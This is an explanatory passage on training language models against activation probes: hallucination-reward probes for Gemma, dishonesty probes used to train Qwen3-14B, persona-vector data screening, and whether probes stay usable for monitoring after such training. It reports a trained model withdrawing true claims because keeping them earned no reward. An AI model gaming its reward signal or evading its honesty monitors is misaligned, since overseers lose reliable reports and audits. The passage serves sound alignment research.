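Training alone therefore accounts for 10 points. Another 35 points come from the effect of the inserted replies on the rest of the answer, since the model makes fewer false claims once its own corrections are in the text. The drop in total claims, from 64 to 59 per answer, is far too small to explain this effect. The last 13 points come from the repairs themselves, because a repaired claim counts as resolved even though the false statement remains in the text, followed by its correction or retraction.

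The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own replies inserted, already had 31% fewer hallucinations using one reply per claim instead of the best of 32. By the same formula, the trained model achieves a reduction of about 57% with one reply, so training adds roughly 25 points and choosing among 32 replies adds only one or two. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the replies they had collected to train the reward probes. This reduced hallucinations by 39%, though they tested it with only one seed. Using the probes as a reward therefore seems to have worked better than training Gemma to imitate the collected replies.

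The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer, and training also made the model more likely to alter or withdraw these claims. The original Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of them, depending on the seed, but the trained model kept almost none, because keeping a claim earns no reward even if it is true. The 13 points already account for these errors. The trained model properly repaired about 3.1 false claims per answer and altered or withdrew about 0.9 true ones, a net gain of 2.2.

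Other side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while results on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. In about 3% of answers with inserted replies, an early mistake disrupted the text that followed. In one such answer, the model wrongly said it had never heard of the court case it was discussing, then kept writing about the case and retracting what it had written.

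### The cost of the reward

Grading every reply in the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone, at $35 per thousand searches and 32,768 replies per step. Computing the rewards with the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost about $3,818, or about a ninetieth as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of training the reward probes. At the same search price, grading the roughly 660,000 replies would cost about $23,000. Including that cost reduces the advantage from 90-fold to about 13-fold, which is still large and would grow with longer training.

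### Whether the reward depends on the model's beliefs

Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's belief, or degree of uncertainty, about a claim. But the method can work even if this interpretation is wrong. The reward probes learned to predict Gemini's grades, and training only requires them to predict those grades well on the replies the model writes during training. A classifier that read only the text could replace the probes if it were equally accurate.

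The researchers compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgements. The original model wrote 256 replies to each false claim that the probes had caught. Choosing a reply with the reward probes resolved 34% of these claims, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own replies and 17% with a single unselected reply. An earlier version of the policy hallucinated more after being trained on Gemma's grades. The probes clearly work better than asking Gemma, but they had learned from about 628,000 graded replies. Comparing them with a text classifier trained on the same replies would better test whether the activations are needed.

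It is also unclear which model's beliefs the probe would be reading. The trained model writes the reply, but the activations come from the original model, so at most they show how the original model interprets another model's text. Belief is also an imperfect target for reducing hallucinations, because a probe that read only Gemma's beliefs would reward false corrections that Gemma believed. Labels based on web searches instead push the probe towards what is true.

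Rewarding the process behind a reply requires information from the model that wrote it. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) points out that different internal processes can produce indistinguishable text, so a reward based on text has to treat them alike. The paper therefore trains a small reward model of about 46 million parameters on signals from the attention mechanism and combines its output with the task reward. Prasad and colleagues' reward can't distinguish these processes when the text is the same, because the original Gemma always produces the same activations for the same text.

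### Training on the model's own activations

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes on the activations of the model being trained, with no other signal for the desired behaviour. In its honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on prompts from Liars' Bench that instruct a model to deceive or to be honest. Each probe k gives token t an output z_k(h_t), which is positive if the token appears dishonest. The model's weights change to reduce

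L = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β·KL,

where T is the set of tokens in the reply. The first term is zero once every output is −1 or lower. The second penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Prasad and colleagues' algorithm sees only the reward for a finished reply, but here the gradient passes through the probe into the model and shows which change in the activations would lower its output. After each update, the researchers also update the probes, using the original labelled texts and the model's current activations.

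The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, with little change in general ability. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, and the researchers selected checkpoints partly by their MASK scores, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller. But a gain of 28 points is too large to dismiss as chance, and MASK scoring doesn't use the probes.

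In the paper's experiments on harmful requests, training made the models' replies much less harmful, but at most 1% of them were explicit refusals. Many replies were disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B. The probe loss penalizes harmful content but doesn't specify what a good answer would be, so the quality of the replies needs a separate check.

### Screening training data with a direction

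Developers can also use a direction before training to decide which examples the model should learn from, as Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, their method starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil", and takes the difference in averages between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Developers can then screen training data by using this direction to estimate how much each example would push the model towards the trait.

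For a prompt x with training answer y, the estimate is the projection difference,

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the trait direction, y′ is the model's own answer and a gives the activations for a prompt and an answer. Suppose a training answer has a value of 3.0 along the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer has a value of 0.5, the difference is 2.5 and training on the example could shift the model a lot. If the model's own answer already has a value of 2.9, the difference is only 0.1 and there is little left to learn.

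Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared the projection difference with a simpler filter, v·a(x, y), which leaves out the model's own answer, and with two methods that use gradients. Influence functions estimate how giving a training example more weight would change the model's output on a test prompt. The researchers' own method, Concept Influence, estimates the change along v instead of the change in output. They show that the projection difference roughly approximates Concept Influence but ignores how a weight change learned from one text affects the activations for another.

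| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Simple filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the gradient methods leave out an expensive preliminary calculation, so the real gap is larger.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on four datasets of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths solutions, with harmless examples making up half of each dataset. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest, retrained the models and had a language model rate how "evil" the retrained models were. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the ratings. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a worse model than training on everything.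 For insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with a selected subset.

Concept Influence performed best. The methods that need less compute beat influence functions when the bad examples, such as extreme opinions, resembled the behaviour being tested. They did much worse on incorrect maths, where the simple filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum has no obviously evil content, so the activations it produces may be of little use for predicting how training on it will change the model.

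The simple filter did best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. Part of the difference in evil ratings may come from using less data, because the rating generally rose with the amount of data. All of these evil ratings are very low on a scale of 0 to 100.

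### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to measure the behaviour without the probe that supplied the training signal. Prasad and colleagues partly do this by having Gemini count the false claims in the finished answers, but Gemini also produced the labels for the probes. If the probes learned some of Gemini's mistakes, training could reinforce those mistakes and the evaluation would score them as improvements. The researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand but give no error rate. A different grader, or people checking a random sample of answers from before and after training, would provide more independent evidence.

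Prasad and colleagues also suggest sending replies to a more compute-intensive verifier when the probe is uncertain, much like the cascades in deployed systems. This would catch borderline cases but not the probe's confident mistakes, so the verifier should also check a random sample of the replies the probe rates highly.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train on interpretability signals, because developers need those signals for audits, while Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that research on doing so is reasonable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests whether probes still work after such training by fitting new linear probes to the finished models. For dishonesty, the new probes' AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model, so a linear probe could still detect dishonesty on similar data. An auditor would also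 want to know whether probes on the trained model work on kinds of lies that were in neither the model's training data nor the probe's.

Probes trained on an earlier version of a model also need checking. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) finds trait directions in the original model and then measures how far each checkpoint has moved along them. This measurement can change because the model's behaviour has changed or because the model encodes the trait differently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results from both one fixed direction and newly trained probes before concluding that a representation has changed.

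A probe's threshold may also need resetting with a few labelled examples, as it did for the statements that OPT wrote. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on a model before reinforcement learning to tell whether the answer to a problem could be derived, then applied it unchanged afterwards. Across ten runs, the probe's average output ranged from 22 to 27 for derivable problems and from 2 to 13 for underivable ones. The probe still separated the two groups on average, but both averages were above its original threshold of zero, so it would have classified the average underivable problem as derivable.
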